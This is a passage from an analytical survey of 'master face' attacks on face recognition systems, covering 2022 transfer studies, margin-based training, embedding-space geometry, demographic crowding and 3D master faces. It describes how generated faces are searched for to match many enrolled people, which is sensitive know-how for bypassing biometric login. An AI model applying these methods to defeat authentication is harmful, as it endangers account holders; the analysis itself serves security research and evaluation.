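An organisation can guard against most of these attacks before login by supervising enrolment, refusing uploaded photos, and checking where its models and training data come from. Those precautions do nothing against a generated master face or an altered photo presented at login, since the attacker never touches the target system beforehand. But an attacker without the target's own model has to rely on transfer, meaning that an attack made using another model also works on the target's. Transfer gave Amada's photos little or no advantage, and the Ottawa team did not test it.

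## Newer recognition models resist, 2022

Two studies in 2022 made master faces look much less dangerous. The first took faces that earlier groups had made with older recognition models and tested them on newer ones, where they matched people about as often as photos of strangers did. The second used newer models to search for new master faces. The ones it found matched several times more people than expected by chance, but far fewer than master faces had matched on the older models.

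### Old master faces on six newer models

Terhörst and colleagues tested master faces from both earlier groups and presented the results at a biometrics conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2022. Nguyen and colleagues had written in 2020 that their faces could generalise "in some cases", but the only recent model they tested, an ArcFace model in their follow-up, was far less accurate than it should have been. The Tel Aviv group had not tested whether its faces transferred to other models.

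The six newer models were ArcFace, CurricularFace, two versions of ElasticFace, MagFace and QMagFace. QMagFace is MagFace with a similarity score that accounts for image quality, and the two gave nearly identical results. Terhörst and colleagues compared the master faces with everyone in LFW and two other collections. They reported the average share of photos that a single master face matches (sample coverage) and the average share of people it matches (identity coverage). These averages describe what an attacker gains from one try, whereas the 42 to 64 percent from 2021 was the combined coverage of nine faces.

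At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, identity coverage ranged from 0.01 to 0.31 percent. An ordinary photo should match about 0.1 percent of people at that setting. A single Tel Aviv face had matched 17 to 22 percent of new people on the model used to make it. On LFW, the Tel Aviv faces averaged between 0.03 and 0.07 percent, depending on the model. Even if no two of them matched the same person, nine of these faces would together match at most 0.63 percent of people, compared with the 0.9 percent expected from nine ordinary photos.

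Terhörst and colleagues also plotted the similarity scores. With every model and collection, the scores between master faces and real people looked much like those between two different real people.

Both groups had used people from LFW in their searches, yet their faces did no better on LFW than on the other collections. The faces failed even on the population they were made for, so the change of recognition model is enough to explain the failure.

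Some of the numbers can't be right as published, though. Any pair that matches at a strict threshold also matches at a looser one, so coverage can't rise as the false match rate falls. Yet on one of the other collections, the identity coverage of the Tel Aviv faces rises with all six models. With one version of ElasticFace, it goes from 0.19 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 100 to 0.31 percent at 1 in 1,000. The 0.31 percent is the top of the reported range. Without the Tel Aviv results for this collection, the highest identity coverage at 1 in 1,000 is 0.20 percent.

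The sample and identity coverage figures for the Tel Aviv faces are also hard to reconcile. If one matching photo is enough for a person to count as matched, identity coverage should usually be about as high as sample coverage or higher, because people with several photos have several chances to match. This is roughly true of Nguyen's faces on LFW. But at a false match rate of 1 in 10 on CurricularFace, the average Tel Aviv face matched 8.7 percent of LFW's photos and only 1.05 percent of its people. On the full collection, that would mean about 1,155 matching photos belonging to about 60 people. Although a few people in LFW have a great many photos, an ordinary face should match about a tenth of all the people at this threshold. I suspect that the identity column for these faces measures something other than the share of people matched.

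None of this changes the poor results for the old master faces. Their sample coverage on LFW was at most 0.06 percent at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and the score plots don't depend on how people are counted.

The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, however. Terhörst and colleagues tested faces made with old models on new models. They did not test Nguyen's later faces, which came from searches with two models at once to improve transfer. Nor did they make a face with one modern model and try it on another, a case in which Paik, Hwang and colleagues found some transfer in 2026. They also acknowledged that a model might still be vulnerable to master faces made specifically for it. (Their paper includes a calculation of how little a master face could match if a model separated everyone perfectly, but real models don't.)

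### How margin-based training separates people

All six models learned with some kind of margin, the handicap that ArcFace training uses to force a clear gap between people. Deng and colleagues put the three best-known margins into one expression, which replaces the plain cosine between a photo and its own centre:

$$\cos(m_1\theta+m_2)-m_3$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the photo and the centre. SphereFace multiplies this angle by $m_1$, ArcFace adds $m_2$ to it, and CosFace subtracts $m_3$ from its cosine.

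A photo 40 degrees from its own person's centre has a plain cosine of 0.77. With the settings that worked best for Deng and colleagues, SphereFace lowers that score to 0.59 during training, CosFace to 0.42 and ArcFace to 0.36. The scores for other people's centres are not lowered, so under ArcFace a wrong centre 66 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.41, would score higher than the right one. Training then has to move the photo closer to the right centre, further from the wrong one, or both.

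Among the newer methods, MagFace adjusts the margin penalty to the quality of the photo, and ElasticFace draws it at random during training. CurricularFace uses ideas from curriculum learning, in which a network moves from easier examples to harder ones.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect on a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, with and without the ArcFace margin. They measured it for the people used in training and for those in LFW.

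| Average angle | No margin | ArcFace margin |
|---|---|---|
| Photo to own centre, training people | 50.5° | 38.5° |
| Centre to nearest other centre, training people | 59.2° | 65.8° |
| Photo to own centre, LFW | 34.0° | 28.1° |
| Centre to nearest other centre, LFW | 65.6° | 66.6° |

For people in the training collection, the margin tightened each person's cluster and moved neighbouring clusters further apart. For people in LFW, it tightened the clusters by six degrees but moved the nearest neighbours apart by only one. The usual description of margins as spreading people apart therefore fits the training collection much better than it fits new people who enrol in a system later.

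The margin can't fully explain why newer models resist, because SphereFace has one too, and a single master face matched over 17 percent of new people on it. The SphereFace model in the Tel Aviv experiments was smaller, with 20 convolutional layers, and was trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has half a million photos of about 10,000 people. MagFace and ElasticFace use networks of about 100 layers, trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of the MS-Celeb collection with 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people.

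The amount of training data matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues trained the same ArcFace network on CASIA-WebFace and on MS1MV2. At a false match rate of one in a billion, the CASIA-WebFace version accepted 21 percent of genuine pairs and the MS1MV2 version accepted 79 percent. Neither of the 2022 master face studies varied the margin, the network and the training data separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes to resistance.

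### New master faces for newer models

In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) extended the Tel Aviv work to MagFace and both versions of ElasticFace. They kept the greedy search but used a newer version of StyleGAN. They again generated a separate set of nine faces for each model.

The table gives the share of people in LFW matched by nine faces at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. The last column translates this into photos of strangers. If a set of faces has coverage $C$ and the false match rate is $f$, the number of independent strangers' photos that would match as many people is

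$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| Recognition model | Coverage by nine master faces | Strangers' photos with the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 43.8% | about 580 |
| SphereFace | 44.2% | about 580 |
| MagFace | 8.6% | about 90 |
| ElasticFace (ArcFace version) | 6.9% | about 70 |
| ElasticFace (CosFace version) | 6.4% | about 65 |

Nine strangers' faces would match about 0.9 percent of people, and the new faces matched seven to ten times as many. On the older models, nine generated faces had matched nearly fifty times as many as chance would predict. The newer models are much more resistant at the same nominal false match rate, but an attacker with the right model still has an advantage. Friedlander and colleagues call the result a considerable weakness. If the figures held for new people, nine tries would open six to nine accounts in a hundred instead of one.

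They probably wouldn't hold completely, because these sets, like the 2021 ones, were scored on the same 5,749 people used in the search.

MagFace and the two ElasticFace models appear in both 2022 studies, so their results can be compared fairly directly. On LFW, at a nominal false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the old Tel Aviv faces matched an average of 0.05 to 0.07 percent of people on these three models. The nine faces made for each model added an average of 0.7 to 1.0 percent each, ten to twenty times as many, even though the greedy search counted only people whom no earlier face had matched.

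The studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different things. Terhörst and colleagues tested whether master faces made for one model work on another, and found that these old faces did not. Friedlander and colleagues found that newer models have master faces of their own. They did not test whether their new faces transfer to other models, and left improving transfer to future work.

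The transfer results matter more for a stranger at a login screen who knows nothing about the system, while the results for faces made for MagFace and ElasticFace matter more for an attacker who has a copy of the model or knows which freely available model a product uses. According to Paik, Hwang and colleagues, researchers came to believe that master faces work only on outdated systems. The transfer results supported that belief, but the results for faces made for MagFace and ElasticFace did not.

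### People left out of the search

Friedlander and colleagues also tested their sets of nine on people who were not used to find them, which the 2021 study had not done. They chose people from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) so that its four ethnic groups appeared in roughly their proportions in the world population. They searched for master faces using 6,223 people and tested them on another 1,559.

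At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, some of the older models rejected too many genuine pairs to be useful on this collection. SphereFace rejected about 30 percent. The researchers therefore set each threshold at the equal error rate, where false matches and missed genuine matches occur at the same rate. The equal error rate was about 4 percent for the three older models, 0.4 percent for MagFace and 0.3 percent for both versions of ElasticFace.

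The chance baseline varies between models because of these thresholds. At a 4 percent false match rate, nine independent strangers together match $1-0.96^9$, or about 31 percent of people. At 0.3 percent, they match less than 3 percent. The table lists this baseline beside the results of the complete search method.

| Recognition model | Nine strangers, by chance | Nine master faces, people used in the search | Nine master faces, new people | Strangers' photos matching as many new people |
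|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 31% | 84.2% | 84.8% | about 46 |
| FaceNet | 31% | 72.6% | 70.0% | about 30 |
| SphereFace | 31% | 73.3% | 70.0% | about 30 |
| MagFace | 3.5% | 22.6% | 14.7% | about 40 |
| ElasticFace (ArcFace version) | 2.7% | 13.2% | 6.2% | about 21 |
| ElasticFace (CosFace version) | 2.7% | 14.9% | 6.9% | about 24 |

Both sets of generated faces did between two and three times as well as chance, although the match rate was 85 percent for Dlib and only 6 percent for ElasticFace. The Dlib figure is the most striking in the paper, but nine random photos would already get an attacker into nearly a third of accounts at that threshold.

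Comparing the master faces with photos of strangers gives a similar result. Depending on the model, nine master faces matched about as many people as 21 to 46 ordinary faces would, and MagFace's figure fell in the middle of those for the older models. These figures are approximate because the paper rounds the equal error rates, and rounding a rate of 0.3 percent could shift the result by up to a fifth.

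This comparison tests the newer models at much stricter thresholds, so it doesn't show that they are no better. The threshold matters a lot. FaceNet's nine faces matched as many people as about 580 strangers' faces would on LFW at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, but only as many as 30 would on RFW at 4 percent, though the two tests also used different people. The LFW comparison is the better guide to how the models differ, because FaceNet, SphereFace, MagFace and ElasticFace all had the same nominal false match rate there.

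RFW is more informative about overfitting, meaning that a search adapts to the particular people used in it. On the three older models, the faces matched new people almost as often as they matched the people used in the search. With new people, coverage fell by about a third on MagFace and by more than half on ElasticFace. A search on a newer model has fewer matches to guide it, so chance features of individual photos probably influence it more.

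If the LFW results shrank in the same proportions, nine faces would match roughly 3 to 6 percent of new people, compared with 0.9 percent by chance. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different thresholds and people, but I think it is a fairer guess at what the attack achieves than the 6 to 9 percent in the paper's main table.

Could a better image generator raise coverage on ElasticFace much further? Friedlander and colleagues looked at an easier problem, in which the attacker may present any embedding and doesn't need to produce an image. They grouped RFW's embeddings into nine clusters and counted the people who matched at least one cluster centre. For Dlib the nine centres covered 99.2 percent, but for the ArcFace version of ElasticFace only 23.0 percent. The generated faces had reached 13.2 percent of the people used in the search. So there is some room for improvement,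 but ElasticFace's embeddings seem to be too widely scattered for nine points chosen this way to cover most of them. (Clustering does not necessarily find the best nine points.)

### Were the test people really new?

People who were not used in the search for master faces may still be in the recognition model's training collection. This matters because training separates the people in that collection more strongly than it separates strangers, as Deng's angles show.

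Many of the people in LFW's standard test photos also appear in MS1MV2, the collection used to train MagFace and ElasticFace. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) counted 2,009 of them, or 47 percent of the people in the test photos. They used another recognition model to find the closest pairs between the two collections, then had people check them.

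The overlap between training and test data may be worse for RFW, because Wang, Deng and colleagues took its photos from MS-Celeb, the same source as MS1MV2 (*Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, 2018). They removed people who also appeared in CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2, another common training collection. That made RFW a fair test for FaceNet and SphereFace, which were trained on CASIA-WebFace, but not for models trained on MS-Celeb. The overlap can be large. *Mis-classified Vector Guided Softmax Loss for Face Recognition* (2019) removed 14,186 people from another cleaned version of MS-Celeb because they also appeared in test collections, including LFW and RFW, which has only about 12,000 people.

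So the tenfold gap on RFW, where the older models have an equal error rate of 4 percent and the newer ones 0.3 to 0.4 percent, probably exaggerates how much better the newer models are at recognizing people who weren't in their training data.

Testing a recognition model on people it saw in training can also distort a threshold set for a fixed false match rate. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Contamination at the Operating Point* using IJB-C, a larger test collection. They removed those people from the test without changing the model. Keeping the same false match rate then required a stricter threshold, so the model rejected more genuine pairs. It rejected 3.6 times as many at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 13.9 times as many at 1 in a million. The effect grows as the threshold gets stricter, so it may be smaller at the rate of 1 in 1,000 used for master faces.

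A threshold tuned on faces the model has already seen helps an attacker, because it lets through more strangers than its nominal rate suggests. Master faces might therefore match more people in a real system than they did in these tests. But so would ordinary photos, and neither 2022 study shows which would gain more. Finding out would require repeating the search on MagFace or ElasticFace with test people the model had never seen.

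## Why one face can match many: the geometry of face embeddings

MagFace and ElasticFace have master faces, even though their training pushes each person's photos away from everyone else's. A master face can exist only if some point in the embedding space is close to many people's embeddings at once. A model that spread people evenly would have no such points, but measured error rates show that real models spread them very unevenly.

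### A match as a cap on a sphere

Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. The points within the match threshold of any embedding form a cap, like the part of the globe within a certain distance of the North Pole. A face matches everyone whose embedding lies in its cap, so a master face is one whose cap contains unusually many people's embeddings.

If people were evenly spread, every cap would hold the same share of them, equal to its share of the surface. In $d$ dimensions, a cap that reaches out to an angle $\theta$ covers

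$$p(\theta)=\frac{\int_0^{\theta}\sin^{d-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{d-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}$$

The integrals add up thin rings around the centre of the cap, and the size of the ring at angle $\varphi$ is proportional to $\sin^{d-2}\varphi$. On an ordinary globe the exponent is 1, so the rings grow gradually towards the equator. With 512 numbers per embedding the exponent is 510, and nearly all of the surface lies within about 8 degrees of the equator.

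For newer models, Terhörst and colleagues associate a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 with a distance threshold of 1.12, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.37 or an angle of 68 degrees. A cap of that size covers 38 percent of a circle and 31 percent of an ordinary sphere, but only 7 millionths of a sphere in 128 dimensions. The table applies the formula to 512 dimensions and the three thresholds they give.

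| Measured false match rate | Distance threshold | Cosine | Angle | False match rate if people were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 77.4° | about 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 72.3° | about 1 in $10^{12}$ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.12 | 0.37 | 68.1° | about 1 in $10^{18}$ |

At the strictest of these thresholds, real people match each other by mistake about $10^{14}$ times as often as evenly spread points would, so the embeddings of real faces must fill the sphere very unevenly. This conclusion also holds at looser thresholds. Paik and Hwang measured four open models and found that cosine thresholds of 0.23 to 0.29 gave a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At those thresholds, evenly spread points in 512 dimensions would match by mistake between 6 times in 100 million comparisons and 2 times in 100 billion.

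An evenly filled sphere would need about 94 dimensions to produce the measured false match rate of 1 in 10,000 at a distance of 1.12, but about 112 to produce the measured rate of 1 in 100 at 1.25. The 112-dimensional sphere would produce only a quarter of the false matches measured at 1.12. Real faces are therefore not just spread evenly over a sphere with fewer dimensions, because very similar pairs are more common than an even spread would allow.

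### One point can match people who don't match each other

An uneven spread explains false matches, but it doesn't guarantee a master face. If real faces filled a 94-dimensional sphere evenly, strangers would still match once in 10,000 comparisons, but no face would match more people than any other. A master face needs a cap that contains many more faces than the average person's cap does.

The obvious way for one face to match many people is for their embeddings to form a tight cluster. Suppose the embeddings of 1 percent of people are so close together that these people all match one another, and nobody else matches anyone. The false match rate is then $0.01^2$, or 1 in 10,000, and a face in the cluster matches 1 percent of people, a hundred times as many as average. Terhörst and colleagues were thinking of such a cluster when they objected that the people in it might already match each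 other, which a good model should prevent.

The master faces of 2021 can't have worked mainly in this way. A clump of people who all match each other adds $p^2$ to the false match rate, where $p$ is their share of all people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a clump can therefore hold at most 3.2 percent of people. Single faces made by Shmelkin and colleagues matched about 17 percent of new people on FaceNet and SphereFace at that nominal rate. Pairs of these matched people make up 2.9 percent of all pairs, but only 0.1 percent of all pairs match, so at most 3.5 percent of the pairs among them can match. Even if the true false match rate were five times the nominal one, more than four in five of those pairs would not match.

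A globe shows how this is possible. Two cities can each be 60 degrees from the North Pole and, if they are on opposite sides, 120 degrees from each other. In 512 dimensions there are vastly more directions in which to leave the pole, and two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle apart. Let $m$ be a master face and let each person's embedding be

$$x_i = c\,m+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,u_i$$

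where $c$ is the similarity to the master face and $u_i$ is the direction in which person $i$ departs from it. The similarity between two of these people is then

$$x_i\cdot x_j=c^2+(1-c^2)\,u_i\cdot u_j\approx c^2$$

With $c=0.37$, everyone is 68 degrees from the master face, just close enough to match it. But their similarity to one another is only about 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. If the directions $u_i$ are random, about two in ten billion comparisons between these people produce a match.

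Conversely, if a large group has an average pairwise similarity of $\rho$, the direction of its average embedding has an average similarity of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ to the members. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself, so if people have an average similarity of only 0.14 to each other, their average similarity to that direction is about 0.37. So a model can be good at telling pairs of people apart and still have a point in its embedding space that matches many of them.

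A resemblance of 0.14 is still much more than two people usually have. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured distances between people in LFW on five models. On the four that use cosine similarity, including two trained with ArcFace, different people had an average similarity of only 0.004 to 0.007. The best central point would therefore have an average similarity of 0.06 to 0.08 to everyone, far below any threshold in use. People resemble one another more on FaceNet, the older model, where an average distance of 1.376 implies a similarity of about 0.05 between people and 0.23 to the central point. That is still well below the 0.44 that the Ottawa team used as a threshold for its copy of FaceNet. None of these models has a single point that is close to everybody, so a master face has to match a group whose members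 resemble one another more than people in general do.

Paik and Hwang connect this to fuzzy min-entropy, a measure from cryptography of how hard a biometric is to guess. It is based on the fullest cap:

$$H=-\log_2\ \max_x\ \Pr[\text{a random person lies in the cap around } x]$$

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, using a stranger's photo to pass as someone else is about as hard as guessing a 10-bit secret. But one master face matched 16.6 percent of new people on FaceNet, so for an attacker using the best single face, the difficulty on LFW was at most 2.6 bits.

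### How much could one face match if the model made no mistakes?

Terhörst and colleagues approached the question from the opposite end. They imagined a model that never confuses two people and calculated how many of them a master face could still match. Their argument compares two numbers for a given threshold distance $r$ and dimension $d$:

- The face capacity is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere with every two more than $r$ apart.
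- The maximum coverage is the largest number of such people who can all be within $r$ of one master face.

To find the capacity, they spread $n$ points over the sphere by minimising the sum of $1/D$ over all pairs, where $D$ is the distance between two points. Equal electric charges on a ball tend to settle into positions that minimise the same sum. They then raised $n$ until neighbouring points came too close. For the coverage, they tried to place as many people as possible around a master face without any two of those people matching each other.

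If face embeddings lay on a circle, a threshold distance of 0.4 would mean that two people must be at least 23 degrees apart for the system to tell them apart, so at most 15 people would fit. A master face halfway between two neighbours would match both, or 13.3 percent of the people on the circle. For an ordinary sphere with the same threshold, Terhörst and colleagues put the highest possible share at 7.5 percent.

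The calculations become very slow in higher dimensions, so the researchers solved them only for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted curves to the results. The capacity followed an exponential curve,

$$N(r,d)=\exp\bigl[d\,(0.993-0.436\,r)+3.701-3.706\,r\bigr]$$

and the coverage a curve that grows only with $d^3$. An exponential soon outruns a cubic, so the share of places that one face can cover shrinks towards nothing. They concluded that, with perfect separation, an effective master face is possible only in very low dimensions, such as fewer than ten.

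The curves fail at 512 dimensions, even as a guide to magnitude. Extending them there from 10 dimensions is a huge extrapolation, and Terhörst and colleagues recommend using them only for a general idea of the magnitude. They also report that an outlier at eight dimensions made the capacity fit worse. At a threshold of 1.12 and 512 dimensions, the curves give a capacity of about $10^{112}$ people and a coverage of about 6 million, so one face would cover a share of about $10^{-105}$. That share is impossibly small, because a cap averaged over all positions on the sphere holds a share of the people equal to its share of the surface, $1.2\times10^{-18}$, and the best cap must hold at least that much.

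The cubic curve for coverage is also wrong in high dimensions. Suppose people are added one at a time to the ring of points that only just match the master face, each at a spot where they match nobody already there. Each person blocks about two ten-billionths of the ring, so nearly five billion people can always be added, but the cubic curve allows only about 6 million. This guaranteed minimum also grows exponentially, but by only about 4 percent for each added dimension, so it would be hard to distinguish from a cubic between 3 and 10 dimensions.

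The same argument applied to the whole sphere shows that it has room for at least $8\times10^{17}$ people who don't match each other. If both lower bounds were close to the true numbers, a master face would cover about six in every billion available places. So it is probably still true that one face can cover only a tiny share of the places.

However, the share of available places that a master face covers is different from the share of people it matches. The sphere has room for at least a hundred million times as many people as are alive. A model could therefore keep every two people apart and still put more than half of humanity within reach of one master face, because there is room around it for five billion people who don't match one another. Nothing suggests that any real model does this, but to rule out master faces, a model has to spread people out as well as separate them. The capacity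 argument depends on this spreading because it compares coverage with a completely full sphere.

Real models don't meet the assumption of perfect separation either. Terhörst and colleagues took the distances for their high-dimensional estimates from the false match rates of existing models. At a distance of 1.12, those models falsely match one in 10,000 pairs of different people, while the imagined model makes no false matches. The calculation therefore describes what a much better model might achieve, and the results for MagFace and ElasticFace show that the models of 2022 were still some way from it.

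### Looking for the crowded regions

Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2021 that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space. A search that rewards similarity to many people would gradually move into such an area.

They supported this with maps made by UMAP, a method that flattens many dimensions into two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. On one map, the faces that matched a master face surround it, and those that did not match are scattered further away. This is weak evidence, because a match means that two embeddings are close, so a similar picture could be drawn around any face with enough matches. Other maps show the estimated density of the LFW and MOBIO embeddings, and the finished master faces sit in dense areas, often near the edge of a cluster. Leroy and colleagues caution, about their own UMAP maps, that the method does not accurately preserve distances,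 so an area that looks crowded on the flat map may be less crowded in the original space.

The maps also show dense areas in an ArcFace model, and one master face made with two other models lay in the middle of them. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that margin-based training does not remove crowding. Their copy of ArcFace made far more errors than such models normally do, so it may not be typical.

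Cluster centres are better evidence, because researchers can count matches in the full embedding space. Shmelkin and colleagues sorted Dlib's 128-dimensional embeddings of LFW into nine groups with k-means, a standard method that moves each centre to the average of its group until the groups stop changing. At Dlib's usual threshold, 91.6 percent of the 5,749 people were close enough to match at least one of the nine centres.

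With the centres that Friedlander and colleagues found on RFW, coverage had ranged from 99.2 percent for Dlib to 23.0 percent for the ArcFace version of ElasticFace, but much of that gap comes from Dlib's looser threshold. It would take roughly 120 photos of strangers to match as many people as Dlib's nine centres, and roughly 90 to match as many as ElasticFace's. Relative to the errors it makes anyway, the newer model is therefore not much less crowded than the old one. It makes far fewer errors at a far stricter threshold, and this keeps the absolute coverage down. (Both conversions depend on rounded error rates.)

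### Centres without faces

An attacker who had nine points in embedding space that covered over 90 percent of LFW would want to turn them into pictures. Before settling on a search of StyleGAN's latent space, Shmelkin and colleagues trained a small network to turn Dlib's 128-number embeddings back into images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained it on the Flickr portraits used to train StyleGAN, reducing the pixel differences between each original photo and its reconstruction.

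The network worked well on the embeddings of real photos but badly on the cluster centres. Dlib's own detector found a face in only two of the nine pictures. The best picture matched about 2 percent of people, while an ordinary generated face found by random search had matched more than twice as many.

A likely reason is that the centres are unlike any embedding the network was trained on. An average of many vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the vectors, so a centre can lie inside the shell where the embeddings of real faces lie. The average is also the point with the smallest mean squared distance to its group. For a model like Dlib that uses straight-line distance, this gives the centre an advantage that a real face may not be able to match. The 91.6 percent therefore measures how crowded the embeddings are, and probably overestimates what nine images could do. The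 best nine generated faces reached 64 percent.

The failure is also weak evidence about how better ways of making images would perform. The network had only five layers and was trained to produce similar pixels, without any requirement that its output have the right embedding. The embeddings of the Ottawa team's altered photos did get close enough to chosen points to match many people.

### Who is close to a master face

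Embedding spaces are organised partly by visible traits, so crowding affects some people more than others, which makes it a greater concern for fairness. Men end up near other men, and old people near other old people, even though training uses only names as labels and the formula it minimises has no term for sex or age.

Leroy and colleagues tested whether attributes such as sex, glasses and smiling affect how face embeddings are arranged, using photos of 1,965 celebrities and 40 yes-or-no attributes. For each attribute, they picked one photo per person and compared the distances between people with the same value to the distances between people with different values. If the attribute had no effect, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution. On all five models, the distributions differed significantly for a large majority of the attributes. Men and women formed clearly separate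 regions on the maps of both FaceNet and ArcFace.

The attributes with the strongest effect tended to be those that stay the same in all photos of a person. This makes sense, because they help the network recognise someone in a way that a smile does not. The comparison also suggests that FaceNet's space depends more on these traits than ArcFace's does. That fits with the greater success of master faces on FaceNet, though the models differ in too many ways to treat this dependence as the cause.

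Shared traits can supply the faint resemblance that lets one point match many people. They may also explain why so many early master faces looked like old men. Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation for the old men as for the boys. Most people in the training collections they examined were between 21 and 40, so the models may be poor at telling older faces apart too. Shmelkin and colleagues point to the limited variety among older white men. They also suggest that training on faces of different ages teaches the models to ignore some signs of age, which could help an older face match younger people.

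These explanations are compatible, and neither research group tested them against each other. The make-up of the collection also matters. Both groups searched among mostly male faces, and a search that counts matches or averages similarities tends to move toward the most common kinds of face. The greedy searches in the Tel Aviv work eventually moved on to less common kinds and produced faces of several ethnicities and ages.

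Paik and Hwang's 2026 master faces, made for Amazon's face comparison service, suggest that appearance is a poor guide to whom a face matches. All five faces in the set they show look like white men, but at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 they matched women and people who were not white. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the way they turned embeddings into images. Their method builds each face from a limited set of directions taken from a large collection of web photos, and such collections tend to contain too many white men. The resulting image can look like a white man even when its embedding is close enough to match those of very different people. Paik and Hwang show examples of the people matched but don't count them by group, so we can't tell whether everyone was equally at risk.

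Because face embeddings group people by traits, an overall false match rate can also be misleading for particular people. Suppose a population has 20 equally large groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and a model only confuses people within the same group. Only one pair in 20 comes from the same group, so an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 means a rate of 1 in 50 within each group. If instead all the confusion occurred in just one of these groups, 40 percent of the pairs within it would match. Real models are less extreme because they also confuse people across groups, but NIST prefers test pairs of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity because of the same problem.

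People in a crowded group are therefore at greater risk from both ordinary strangers and master faces. An attacker who knows roughly who uses a system, such as the residents of a retirement home, could search for faces that match that group instead of the whole population.

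## Master faces for 3D recognition, 2022 to 2025

Some recognition systems measure the shape of a face as well as its appearance. A flat photograph of a master face has the wrong shape, so 3D recognition looked like a possible defence. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *3D Morphable Master Face* that attacks designed for 2D systems fail against 3D recognition. An attacker might instead search for a face whose shape also matches many people. Two research groups have tried this in simulation.

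### Measuring shape instead of colour

Most 3D recognition models take a depth image, in which each pixel records distance instead of colour. Some add surface normals, which give the direction the skin faces at each point. *Learning from Millions of 3D Scans for Large-scale 3D Face Recognition* (Gilani and Mian, 2017) introduced FR3DNet, which takes the depth at each pixel and two angles that give the direction of the normal. These three numbers replace the red, green and blue values of an ordinary picture, so the rest of the network can work much like a 2D one.

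Shape has advantages for recognition because make-up and changes in lighting alter a photo far more than they alter the distance from the nose to the cheeks. Among 1,853 people, FR3DNet ranked the right person first for 95.5 percent of 3D scans, while an older photo model did so for 90.9 percent of the matching colour images.

The disadvantage of 3D recognition is a shortage of data. *3D Face Recognition* (2021) notes that researchers can't collect 3D faces by crawling the web, as they do with photos. Gilani and Mian trained FR3DNet on 100,005 identities, but only 1,785 of these were real people. They made most of the others by averaging pairs of real faces. 2D models separate new people better after training on more data, so 3D models, with less data, might have crowded regions too.

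### Nine 3D faces for half of a small database

Friedlander and colleagues tested this in the same 2022 paper as their attacks on MagFace and ElasticFace. They had no good generator of 3D faces, so they combined two existing tools. StyleGAN2 produced a portrait, and a second network estimated the 3D shape behind it. They computed a depth image and surface normals from that shape and gave them to the recognition model. The search still varied only StyleGAN2's latent vector, and it again removed the people each face matched before looking for the next one.

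Friedlander and colleagues attacked FR3DNet and a 2017 model by Kim and colleagues, which was trained first on photos and then on depth images. They also built a combined system that accepted someone only if FaceNet matched the colour image and FR3DNet matched the shape. They used one scan each of 116 people from a collection that Gupta, Castleman and colleagues (2010) describe in *Texas 3D Face Recognition Database*. The collection has 1,149 pairs of colour and depth images, taken with a stereo camera.

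In the table, the chance column assumes nine independent strangers at each system's equal error rate.

| System | Equal error rate | Nine strangers, by chance | At most nine master faces | Strangers matching as many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 3.6% | 28% | 45.7% (53 people) | about 17 |
| FR3DNet | 0.9% | 7.8% | 50.9% (59 people) | about 79 |
| FaceNet and FR3DNet together | 0.4% | 3.5% | 57.8% (67 people) | about 215 |

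For the combined system, the baseline is $1-0.996^9$, or 3.5 percent, so the master faces matched about sixteen times as many people as expected by chance. On Kim's model, they matched less than twice the number expected by chance.

A system with two checks had the highest coverage, even though adding a second check at fixed thresholds can only remove matches. Friedlander and colleagues chose a new pair of thresholds for the combined system, at its own equal error rate. If the two models made independent mistakes, each could accept 6.3 percent of strangers and the pair would still accept only 0.4 percent ($0.063^2\approx0.004$). Each check was therefore probably looser than it would have been alone, which could let a face made to pass both match more people.

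A more serious problem with the coverage figures is that Friedlander and colleagues searched for the faces and scored them on the same 116 people. In so small a group, a greedy search can reach high coverage by chance. Suppose every generated face had an independent 0.9 percent chance of matching each person, and each search tried 26,400 faces, as in the 2D experiments. The best face would match about seven people, and nine rounds would match about 57 in total, close to the 59 reported for FR3DNet.

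Luck can't fully explain the results, because real matches are not independent. One 3D master face matched more than 32 percent of the database by itself, or at least 38 people. If matches were independent, the best of 26,400 faces would match only about 14 people, even at the loose threshold of Kim's model. Some later searches, however, found nobody new to match. The best single face is therefore good evidence that these models have crowded regions, but the totals for nine faces are little help in estimating how many new people an attacker could match.

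The thresholds were also loose, and Friedlander and colleagues set them using the whole Texas database, including the people they attacked. High identification accuracy doesn't rule out such attacks. Gilani and Mian report that FR3DNet ranked the right person first for every Texas scan, but that only requires the right person to score higher than everyone else. Several wrong people may still score above the match threshold.

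### A face with separate controls

Liang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2020 master faces, searched for 3D faces directly. They replaced StyleGAN with a 3D morphable face model, a formula that turns a short list of numbers into a face surface.

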